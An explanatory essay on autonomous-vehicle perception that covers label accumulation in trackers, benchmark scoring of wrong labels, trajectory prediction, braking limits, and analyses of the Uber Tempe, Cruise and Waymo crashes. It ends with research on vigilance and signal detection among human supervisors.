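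Here $p_c^{\text{old}}$ is the probability of category $c$ from earlier readings, and $p_c^{\text{new}}$ is the detector's latest figure.

Suppose a detector chooses between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" and is right 70 percent of the time. Before the first reading, both are equally likely. Each "pedestrian" reading multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each "bicycle" reading divides them by the same number. After six "pedestrian" and four "bicycle" readings, four of each cancel out. The two remaining "pedestrian" readings give odds of $2.33^2 \approx 5.4$ to 1, or a probability of about 84 percent. The order of the readings makes no difference, so a label that flickered throughout gives the same result as one that changed once.

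The rule assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but they usually aren't. As *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) points out, an object looks much the same in two successive lidar scans, so the classifier is likely to repeat its result, and counting both results makes the tracker overconfident. If the ten readings above were really five pairs of repeats, they would amount to only three independent readings of "pedestrian" and two of "bicycle". The probability would then be 70 percent, the same as after a single reading.

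A persistent error is worse. *COVTrack++* (2026) finds that detectors tend to give an object the same category in neighbouring video frames even when that category is wrong. Ten wrong "bicycle" readings in a row would raise the probability of a bicycle to 99.98 percent under the rule. One remedy, used in the 2020 paper, is to update the label only when the object looks different enough from before. This avoids counting repeats but leaves the tracker with fewer readings. The same method stops classifying an object once the label is certain enough, so a confident early mistake would become permanent.

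### When the category really changes

Sometimes the new label is right. A cyclist who gets off and pushes her bicycle has become a pedestrian, and a tracker that gives heavy weight to earlier labels will be slow to switch to the new one.

Suppose the same 70-percent detector has followed her for five seconds while she was riding. About 35 of its 50 readings are "bicycle" and 15 are "pedestrian", so "bicycle" leads by 20. Once she is on foot, "pedestrian" closes that gap by an average of four in every ten readings, so the tracker needs about 50 more readings to reach even odds. That takes another five seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 100 metres.

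Some label memories make this worse by design. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023) gives each new label less weight the longer an object has been in view, on the assumption that its category is unlikely to change. That is reasonable for animals, the method's intended use, but road users can change category when they get off a bicycle or scooter or out of a car.

A simple fix is to cap the confidence in the accumulated label. *Multi-resolution Rescored ByteTrack for Video Object Detection on Ultra-low-power Embedded Systems* (2024) does this so that old labels can't block later corrections. With a cap of 95 percent in the cyclist example, four more "pedestrian" than "bicycle" readings would be enough to change the label, which takes about a second on average. However, four wrong readings in a row can also change it.

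Schäfer and colleagues use a different kind of limit. Their software keeps a running estimate of the object's size but no record of its past labels. At each reading, it multiplies the weight of the old evidence by 0.92, so evidence loses half its weight in about 0.8 seconds. They found that with a factor of 0.95 or more, the estimate began to get stuck at one size.

Besides how long a new label lasts, an object's speed and outline can help distinguish a real change from a flickering label. Both stay much the same when the label flickers. When a cyclist dismounts, she slows down and her outline changes because she is now standing beside the bicycle. A tracker could use these signs to accept a real change sooner, though a cyclist also slows down when braking for a junction.

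In both cases she is the same person in the same place, so there is no good reason to discard her past positions. But old positions can distort the speed estimate for a while after she changes speed. Suppose she goes abruptly from riding at 5 metres per second to walking at 1.4. Half a second later, a line fitted to the last 11 readings still gives a speed of 3.2 metres per second. A tracker that uses only the most recent readings would adapt faster, but it would have the large errors shown in the upper rows of the table.

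### Several motion models at once

A tracker can avoid relying on the label for its predictions by running several motion models side by side and letting the measurements choose between them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *IMM-MOT*, use four. Two assume that the object moves in a straight line, at constant speed or constant acceleration, and the other two add a constant rate of turn. The overall prediction is an average of the four, weighted by the probability of each model. After a new detection, the weights change according to

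$$\mu_i = \frac{c_i \Lambda_i}{\sum_j c_j \Lambda_j}$$

where $\Lambda_i$ measures how well model $i$ predicted the new position. The term $c_i$ is the model's probability beforehand, and it includes a chance that the object has just switched from one kind of movement to another.

An example with two equally weighted models shows how quickly this works. One assumes a person is standing still, and the other assumes she is walking at 1.4 metres per second. After a tenth of a second, their predicted positions are 0.14 metres apart. If the new reading falls exactly where the walking model predicted and the typical error is 0.1 metres, the walking model's weight rises from 50 to 73 percent, regardless of how the object is labelled.

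Liu and colleagues wanted to track cars that slow, turn and then speed up, which is hard to do with a fixed model for each category. Their tracker scored 73.8 percent on AMOTA, the main nuScenes tracking score, which they say is the best result with the same lidar detector. The score also reflects two other changes to the tracker, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the parallel models. One of these gives recent matches more weight when deciding whether to delete a track, and keeps a track through occasional gaps. That could also help with an object whose label keeps changing, if the tracker matches only within categories.

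Running several models takes so much computing time that many researchers still use only one, according to *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025). The paper proposes a single model that adjusts how strongly it relies on each component of the motion. Neither method helps a track with no history, because all these models need an initial speed.

### Using movement to choose the label

If a category implies a way of moving, then movement is also evidence of the category. Joint tracking and classification runs the motion models for each category and updates the label according to how well they fit. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016), which concerns electronic surveillance rather than road traffic, gives the general rule:

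$$P_{\text{new}}(c) = \frac{L_c\,P_{\text{old}}(c)}{\sum_j L_j\,P_{\text{old}}(j)}$$

$L_c$ is the likelihood of the new measurement under category $c$, averaged over that category's motion models.

Suppose a detector gives the woman pushing a bicycle a probability of 0.6 for "bicycle" and 0.4 for "pedestrian", and she is moving at 1.4 metres per second. If that speed is four times as common among pedestrians as among cyclists, multiplying 0.4 by four gives "pedestrian" a weight of 1.6 against 0.6 for "bicycle", which raises the probability of a pedestrian to about 73 percent. Walking across a traffic lane should be even stronger evidence against "vehicle".

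This seems the most promising remedy for mixed objects, because a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist but moves like a pedestrian. However, it needs a good speed estimate, which takes most of a second to build up, and it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist if both are waiting at the kerb. It could also replace a correct label with a wrong one, because a child running at 4 metres per second moves like a slow cyclist.

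### A roadside test with one wrong label

Schäfer and colleagues tested their tracker on two recordings of about five minutes each, made with a lidar mounted 5.9 metres up on the University of Alberta campus. The software estimates each object's length and width over time and assigns a category by comparing them with the typical dimensions of pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles, cars and trucks. It doesn't use a neural network for this step.

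The tracker produced 51 tracks. Three were false alarms caused by vegetation while the researchers shook the sensor to imitate wind. Of the other 48, the software labelled 47 correctly. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whom it labelled a pedestrian. From the front, a bicycle is about as wide as a person, and its length is hard to measure.

The result is less impressive than 47 out of 48 sounds. Nineteen of the tracks were passes by the same test car, so the software was right about 28 of the other 29 road users. With only 29, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 82 to almost 100 percent. Schäfer and colleagues counted a track as correct if the right label applied for most of its duration, so a label could be wrong for several seconds without affecting the score. The task was also easier than it would be on a moving car, because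 the sensor was fixed to a pole and pointed down.

The one error still matters because automated cars often meet cyclists head-on. The researchers suggest adding a memory of past labels, which would help if the cyclist had come into view from the side, but not if the label had been wrong from the start. The cyclist's speed might have been better evidence. However, the software uses the same motion model for every category, partly because reliable real-time classification is difficult, so speed doesn't affect the label.

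### How benchmarks score a wrong label

Tracking benchmarks combine several kinds of error, and they differ widely in how they treat a wrong label. MOTA, an older score, is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and identity switches) to true objects. AMOTA averages a version of MOTA over many detection thresholds. Benchmarks such as nuScenes calculate AMOTA separately for each category, so a wrong label counts as two errors, as in average precision.

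HOTA is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score, which measures how consistently the tracker links an object's boxes over time. When a benchmark calculates HOTA separately for each category, a wrong label lowers both scores. TETA separates the errors by first matching boxes by location, whatever their labels, and then averaging separate scores for location, association and category.

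If a tracker follows a pedestrian perfectly through ten readings but labels her a bicycle in four of them, it scores 0.6 on both MOTA and HOTA, the same as if it had lost her in those four readings. Under TETA it gets 1 for location, 1 for association and 0.6 for category, an average of 0.87. The higher score is a fair description if the car's software keeps the pedestrian's history when her label changes, but the lower one is closer to the truth if the software discards it.

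The measured improvement also depends on how HOTA is averaged. *Detection Is Not the Finish Line* points out that averaging over categories gives a rare category as much weight as a common one. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, ignoring categories during matching raised HOTA by 1.0 point when averaged over categories, but by only 0.1 when averaged over all detections. The second gain is smaller because cars and pedestrians dominate that average, and the method hardly affected them.

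None of these scores includes the error in speed. They also don't distinguish four wrong labels in a row from four scattered ones, though scattered errors would make a tracker like Uber's lose the object's history several times.

### Checking for inconsistent labels on the road

A car on the road doesn't have the true labels that a benchmark needs, but it can check whether its own labels are consistent. Kang and colleagues call such checks model assertions. Developers write them as short rules that flag output that is probably wrong, such as an object that vanishes for one reading and then returns, or one whose category changes too often. Because the rules don't depend on the detector's confidence, they can catch errors even when that confidence is high.

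Dokhanchi, Fainekos and colleagues express similar rules in quality temporal logic, a formal language that combines time limits with confidence scores. A rule might require that an object labelled "cyclist" with a score above 0.7 should keep that label, with a score above 0.6, in each of the next five readings. A program can test every recording against the rule and find the reading that breaks it. A cyclist who dismounts would also break this rule, although nothing has gone wrong.

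Choosing a limit is the hard part. If a detector is right 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its label changes between successive readings 42 percent of the time, or about four times a second. A rule allowing two changes a second would flag nearly everything. Accumulating the labels first would hide most of the changes, including the flicker the rule is meant to find. The check therefore has to use the raw labels, with a limit based on how much they normally vary.

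In Tempe, a limit of two category changes per second would probably have flagged Herzberg by 2.7 seconds before impact, 2.5 seconds before the operator's only alert. Whether that would have helped depends on how often harmless objects trigger the same rule, and on whether the car would have slowed down or only sounded a chime.

The tracker that Schäfer and colleagues built includes a check of this kind. It calculates the probability that each object exists, and lowers it when the object's box keeps changing shape or its speed fluctuates. In their test, the three tracks that were false alarms averaged below 35 percent, and the tracks of real objects averaged above 50. But the same calculation could also lower the probability for a person pushing a bicycle, if her box alternates between the size of a pedestrian and the size of a cyclist. Unstable readings are a reason to doubt how the car has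 classified her, but a car that instead doubted she was there would be more likely to hit her.

Consistency checks also can't detect an error that never changes. The cyclist riding towards the lidar was labelled a "pedestrian" for most of the track, so a rule against changing labels would have flagged little or nothing.

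## How a wrong label becomes a late brake

A car brakes based on where it expects an object to be, so a wrong label is harmful mainly because it can make the predicted path wrong. According to *ForeSight* (2025), path prediction draws on the road map, the object's past movement and its category. The category helps determine whether to rely on the map or on past movement, since a truck generally follows its lane while a pedestrian may walk across it.

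Suppose a woman pushing a bicycle is 2.8 metres to the left of an automated car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The table shows her predicted position two seconds later under simple rules like Uber's.

| Label | Assumption | Predicted position after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Keeps her measured speed and direction | At the edge of the car's path |
| Bicycle | Rides along the lane at 5 m/s | 10 metres further up the left lane |
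| Vehicle | Drives along the lane at 20 m/s | 40 metres further up the left lane |
| Other | Stays still | Where she is now |

Only the first prediction calls for braking now. With any of the others, the car may not react until she enters its path. At 45 mph it travels 40 metres in those two seconds, but it needs only about 29 metres to stop.

A neural network can learn such habits from recorded traffic instead of rules. It may give more weight to the measured movement than Uber's software did. But if nearly every "vehicle" in its training data followed a lane, it is unlikely to predict that one will move sideways at walking pace.

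### Predictors that receive real detections

Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* that most predictors learn from clean tracks that human annotators have checked, and that researchers often test them on such tracks too. A car on the road has only its own detections. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) measured the difference on nuScenes in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*. They gave two predictors, LaPred and AgentFormer, the output of real detectors and trackers instead of the annotated tracks.

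Their main score resembles average precision. A forecast counts as correct only if the vehicle's detected position is within 2 metres of its true current position, and at least one of its predicted paths ends within 4 metres of where the vehicle went.

| Source of the tracks | LaPred | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated positions and identities | 0.757 | 0.343 |
| Annotated positions, linked by a tracker | 0.730 | 0.317 |
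| MUTR3D camera tracker, larger network | 0.198 | 0.055 |
| MUTR3D camera tracker, smaller network | 0.152 | 0.042 |

Linking positions into tracks reduced performance only slightly when the positions were right. Most of the loss came from detection, largely from vehicles the camera tracker missed altogether. For the vehicles the smaller network did find, LaPred's typical error at the end of the predicted path grew from 2.3 to 3.6 metres. The study covers only moving cars, trucks and buses, so it doesn't measure what happens to a pedestrian with the wrong label.

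Xu and colleagues also tested how heavily the predictors rely on the map. When they gave LaPred an empty map, its score fell from 0.760 to 0.239. Retraining it without a map raised the score only to 0.460. A predictor that relies this heavily on lanes will probably do badly with someone who ignores them.

In 2023, training the detector and the predictor together didn't help enough, even though the predictor then learns from imperfect input. UniAD, a network trained this way, scored 0.117, while LaPred scored 0.143 on UniAD's own detections without any retraining. *PPT* (2024) still described the best way to deal with perception errors as unclear, and proposed training predictors on large numbers of uncorrected tracks. In *Valeo4Cast*, Bursuc, Valle and colleagues went back to separate modules, training each individually and then fine-tuning them one after another so that errors would compound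 less.

Planners have a related problem. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, moved published driving models to new vehicles. On a car with five cameras, one camera detector had an average precision of 0.041 for vehicles, even though the researchers had supplied the correct camera positions. Correcting the assumptions about the original cameras that remained in the network raised the average precision to 0.420.

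Zhu and colleagues also found that a planner trained on human driving can learn to brake in response to the car's current acceleration instead of the scene. The acceleration was one of the planner's inputs, and it showed whether the human driver had already started to brake. On the road, with no human braking first, such a planner would presumably brake late. To counter this, the researchers hid the acceleration in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

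A planner can even drive worse after its test score improves. Conventional extra training raised the planner's score for individual planned paths from 0.698 to 0.809. But in simulated driving, where its earlier decisions affected what happened next, its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 percent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 percent.

Standard detection scores treat every error alike, even though some errors make a collision harder to avoid. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. For a car that must stop, the simplest measure of effort is the required deceleration, $v^2/2d$. At 45 mph, a car that first recognises a pedestrian at 60 metres must brake at 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. At 25 metres, it must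 brake at 8.1, more than Uber's system would apply. *EMPERROR* (2024) trains a model to imitate a detector's mistakes, then searches for plausible mistakes that push the planner towards a collision.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

A confusion matrix records how often a detector gives each label to each kind of object. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn such a matrix into the probability that a car stops for a pedestrian. Their example uses made-up figures:

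| Label assigned | True pedestrian | True other object | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road is a row of cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it covers per time step. It can change speed by only one unit per step. If a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, the car must stop in the cell just before that point; otherwise, it must not stop there.

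At every step the detector assigns a fresh label, and the controller takes it as true. "Pedestrian" makes the car brake for the stopping point, "object" makes it slow to one cell per step, and "empty" makes it speed up. The probability of moving from one state $s$ (a position and a speed) to the next, $s'$, is therefore the sum of the matrix entries for all the labels that cause that move:

$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{y \in O(s,s')} C(y, x)$$

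Here $x$ is what is really on the pavement, $C(y,x)$ is the probability of label $y$, and $O(s,s')$ is the set of labels that lead from $s$ to $s'$. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end with the car stopped in the right cell.

One case is simple enough to do by hand. A car starts at speed 10, exactly 55 cells from the stopping point. Since $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$, it has to slow down at every step. For the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, with a combined probability of 12/15, but the last step requires "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is

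$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

The paper prints 0.895, evidently a misprint for 0.0895. So a detector that labels two-thirds of pedestrians correctly stops this car for only about one in eleven. A slower car does better because it has more steps than it needs to stop, so it can recover from a wrong label.

The figure depends on some harsh assumptions. A real car that lost a step of braking could brake harder on the next one. The method treats each label as independent of the last, whereas real detectors tend to repeat their mistakes. If the first label persisted, this car would stop 67 percent of the time, but in another 20 percent of cases it would label the pavement empty throughout and pass the pedestrian at full speed. The pedestrian also never moves, so the car doesn't have to predict a path.

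The method is most useful for comparing detector settings. Badithela and colleagues build further matrices from a chosen precision and recall. If a car moves one cell per step and one remaining label decides whether it stops, their formulas imply that a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 stops it for 90 percent of pedestrians, but also in 30 percent of cases with no pedestrian. A detector with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 stops it for 60 percent of pedestrians and in only 3 percent of cases with no pedestrian. No setting meets both requirements, to stop for pedestrians and not to stop needlessly. The researchers conclude that maximising recall is not always the best strategy.

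*Pacti* (2023) describes running the calculation backwards, starting with a required probability of stopping and working out how well the detector must perform. If the car above had to stop 99 percent of the time, and needed a suitable label at all ten steps, each label would have to be suitable 99.9 percent of the time.

### Why designers hold back the brakes

A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose an automated car travelling at 45 mph brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a hazard that isn't there. A driver following at the same speed, 20 metres behind (a one-second gap), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the automated car has slowed by 10.5 metres per second, and the second car hits it while going about 23 mph faster. With a two-second gap, the driver behind would stop in time.

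According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These rear-end crashes are consistent with the test cars braking more abruptly than other drivers expected, but the report gives no causes, and drivers also hit cars that have stopped for good reason.

Even a very reliable detector can produce frequent false alarms. Suppose the software checks for emergencies ten times a second and wrongly finds one in every 100,000 checks. The car would then brake hard for no reason about once every three hours, while a real emergency might come once in months of driving, so nearly all of its hard braking would be unnecessary.

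If false alarms are independent, requiring two in a row before braking would eliminate nearly all of them and add a tenth of a second. Uber delayed braking by one second for the same reason, but that is far longer than it takes to rule out a brief glitch.

The other common safeguard limits how hard the car brakes and how quickly the braking builds up. Uber's system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could grow by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second (engineers call this rate jerk). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and started the hold.

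### Braking with 22 metres left

When Uber's software detected the emergency in Tempe, the car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.22 metres per second. The speeds in the NTSB's table imply that it had about 22 metres left before impact. Simplified arithmetic shows the effect of each limit.

If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared at once, its speed at the point of impact would have been

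$$v = \sqrt{19.22^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 17.5 mph. With the jerk limit $j$, the deceleration starts at zero and grows steadily. Until it reaches its maximum, the car's speed and the distance it has covered after $t$ seconds are

$$v(t) = 19.22 - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2, \qquad x(t) = 19.22\,t - \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3$$

Increasing at 5 metres per second cubed, the deceleration would take 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, but the car covers 22 metres in 1.22 seconds. At that point it is still travelling at 15.5 metres per second (34.6 mph).

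Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, braking reaches its maximum after 0.35 seconds, when the car has covered 6.6 metres and slowed to 18.0 metres per second. Over the remaining 15.4 metres, it slows to $\sqrt{18.0^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 15.4} \approx 10.4$ metres per second, or 23.3 mph.

| Braking from 43 mph, 22 metres away | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
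| 9 m/s² at once, roughly what the police found the car could manage on that road | Stops after 20.5 metres |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17.5 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23.3 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 34.6 mph |
| One-second hold, then 7 m/s² at once | 40.7 mph |

These figures leave out the delay before the brakes respond, the slight braking for the turn ahead, and Herzberg's own movement. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached the point of impact nearly half a second later. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would have moved about 0.7 metres further. In most runs of Volvo's simulation, the car missed her for the same reason.

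The hold had the worst effect, but the original jerk limit was nearly as bad. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 34.6 mph carries about four times the energy of one at 17.5 mph.

The label affected the outcome before any of these limits did. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. The car was then about 48 metres away at 44.6 mph, and could have stopped in about 42 metres even with the original limits. If the software had predicted at that point that the woman would cross, it would not have classed the situation as an emergency or triggered the hold.

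### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless car then hit her too, at 9:29 p.m., and dragged her along the road. The car belonged to Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers. Parts of the engineering report are redacted.

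The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, both accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and the woman stepped onto it against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi had been tracking her for 30 seconds. It correctly predicted that she would clear its lane before it arrived, so it kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in the lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

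Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. At least 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras.

At 2.0 seconds the robotaxi stopped tracking her. For the next 1.7 seconds its software classified and tracked her only intermittently, while the car sped up slightly. The first collision threw her into the robotaxi's lane, which she entered at 0.78 seconds, about 6.6 metres ahead of the car. According to the engineers, the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. The arithmetic supports this, since a car braking from 18.4 mph at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 4.8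 metres, which leaves roughly 0.2 seconds for the system to respond.

The software last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and ordered braking and steering at 0.25 seconds. It did so because it detected "occupied space", meaning an object of any kind in the car's way. The order came about half a second after she entered the lane. The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her.

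The car's front left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. The software had registered the collision as a side impact, partly because she was too close to the car for the lidar to detect her well. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact to reach a minimal risk condition, so it set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

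Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body was holding back a wheel, which began to spin, and the car stopped because the software treated this as a fault in its movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff told the law firm's investigators that it was unrealistic to expect the software to track someone through such a collision. They have a point about the last second, because few training examples can show a person thrown from one car into the path of another. But the car did not need to predict her fall, because it had already detected a pedestrian stuck in traffic and then hit by a car one lane away. Koopman argues that either event should have been a warning. The engineers accepted that some human drivers would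 have braked or swerved.

### A towed pickup truck

A prediction can also fail when the label is right. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it said the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup kept facing a different direction from the tow truck.

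Vehicles normally travel in the direction they face, so a predictor that relies on this will be wrong about one travelling backwards. The pickup's measured movement would have been a better guide to its path than its shape. The second collision also shows a weakness of fleets, because both robotaxis ran the same software and made the same mistake. Two human drivers might have judged the odd load differently.

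### Braking without the right label

An occupancy grid divides the road into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. A laser pulse that bounces back from a cell raises the probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. The grid does not classify objects, so a person, a shopping trolley and a fallen ladder all count as obstacles.

Cruise's "occupied space" check made the car brake when the pedestrian label had failed, but only once the pedestrian was directly ahead. Uber's "other" label had much the same limit. A grid helps earlier only if it also predicts which cells will fill next. *Motion Perceiver* (2023) does this for a whole scene at once, and an object's predicted area spreads out as its position becomes less certain. It outperformed earlier models on Waymo's recordings, but the score measured how well predicted and actual occupied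 areas overlap, not how often a car would brake for nothing. Needless braking could be a considerable problem, because steam, spray and drifting plastic bags also return laser pulses, and wider predicted areas will touch the car's path more often.

Independent emergency braking adds a second system with its own sensors and software. Suppose the main system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the backup misses one in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both miss one hazard in 10,000. But a person in dark clothing may be hard for both to detect. If the backup misses six in ten of the hazards that the main system misses, both miss six in 10,000.

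Such overlap is a concern because automatic braking did little to help pedestrians on dark roads in the IIHS figures. These systems also label road users themselves. Volvo's could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist.

In such an arrangement, the two systems' miss rates multiply, but their false alarm rates add, because either system can apply the brakes. If each brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles, the car does so about twice in that distance. Makers can reduce the backup's false alarms by letting it brake only in the last second or two before a predicted collision, when there is little doubt that the car will hit something. The backup then reduces the force of more collisions than it prevents.

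The easiest defence is to slow down a little while the software is unsure. In Tempe, the software had changed its label for Herzberg several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 52 metres away. If the car had slowed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from then on, and braked within Uber's original limits once it detected the emergency, it would have reached her at about 12 mph instead of 35.

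A single false alarm of this kind does little harm. Slowing gently for 1.5 seconds and then speeding up again adds about a quarter of a second to the trip. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react comes just over 2 metres closer, compared with nearly 8 metres if the car in front brakes hard. Frequent false alarms are a bigger problem, because on a busy street a car that slowed for every uncertain label might rarely reach normal speed.

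The planner also needs to receive the uncertainty. Da Silva Martins and colleagues give their predictor a margin of error with each past position, which is wider when the detector is unsure or when several detections could belong to the same person. This made forecasts more accurate on videos of pedestrians. Their method covers uncertainty about position, but not about whether a "bicycle" might be a pedestrian.

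Slowing down when confidence is low doesn't help when the car is confident but wrong, so the car also needs to react to events that are worrying however it has labelled the objects involved. In the Cruise crash, the Nissan hitting the pedestrian was a clear example. If the robotaxi had started braking at 2 metres per second squared at that moment, it would have been travelling at about 8 mph when she entered its lane, and she would have been 11 metres away instead of 6.6.

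## Why people who watch automation stop noticing

When a car is confident but wrong, its supervisor may miss the error because she has been watching for a long time, real errors are so rare that she wants strong evidence before she reacts, or she trusts the car and has turned to something else. Psychologists call the effect of long watching the vigilance decrement. The NTSB described the effect of too much trust, automation complacency, after the Tempe crash. All three causes can occur on one drive, but they need different remedies, since a rest break, for example, does not make hazards more common.

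### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more of the blips as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second. It jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the volunteer had to press a key each time. About one movement in 150 was a double jump. Volunteers caught about 85 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 74 percent in the second, and then got only slightly worse.

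Later experiments found the same pattern with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. A supervisor three hours into a shift may be more tired than one 40 minutes in, but most of this decline has already happened by the 40-minute mark.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, recounts that Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that safety plans that rely on telling operators to concentrate are unlikely to work.

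### Why people overlook rare hazards

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2023) found a similar effect with short dashcam videos. People missed a larger share of the hazards when 4 percent of the videos contained one than when 50 percent did.

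Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, treats noticing as a decision based on unreliable evidence. This suggests that failing to notice is not simply carelessness. Each scene gives the observer an impression of danger. Hazards give stronger impressions on average than harmless scenes, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, $d'$. The observer reports a hazard when the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the observer's criterion.

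If correct decisions cost nothing, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

$$x_c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of scenes that contain a hazard, each $C$ is the penalty for one kind of error, and $x_c$ is measured from the average harmless scene. The observer catches a share $\Phi(d' - x_c)$ of the hazards, where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

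For example, an observer might have a sensitivity of 2 and consider misses and false alarms equally bad. If half the scenes contain hazards, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is 1, so she catches $\Phi(1)$, or 84 percent, of the hazards. If one scene in a hundred contains a hazard, the logarithm is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ and the best criterion rises to 3.3. She then catches $\Phi(-1.3)$, or about 10 percent, although her sensitivity hasn't changed.

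This observer makes the fewest total errors when she misses nine hazards out of ten. In 10,000 scenes with 100 hazards, she misses 90 and raises about 5 false alarms. With a criterion of 1, she would miss only 16 but raise about 1,570 false alarms.

The best strategy changes if a miss costs more than a false alarm:

| Share of hazards | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Hazards caught | False alarms per 10,000 scenes |
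|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 84% | 793 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 44% | 158 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 84% | 1,580 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 98% | 5,560 |

Because hitting a pedestrian is far worse than taking the wheel needlessly, supervisors have reason to react to weak signs of danger, but the rarity of danger can cancel this out. If only one scene in 100,000 calls for action and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best strategy again catches only about 10 percent of those scenes. A test operator whose managers complain about needless takeovers also has a personal reason to wait for stronger evidence.

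Real observers seem to adjust to how often signals occur, though they don't calculate a criterion. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 studies supported the idea that people start by expecting too many signals, then report fewer until they make about as many reports as there are signals. In the example with one hazard in a hundred, someone who made as many reports as there were hazards would catch about 32 percent of them.

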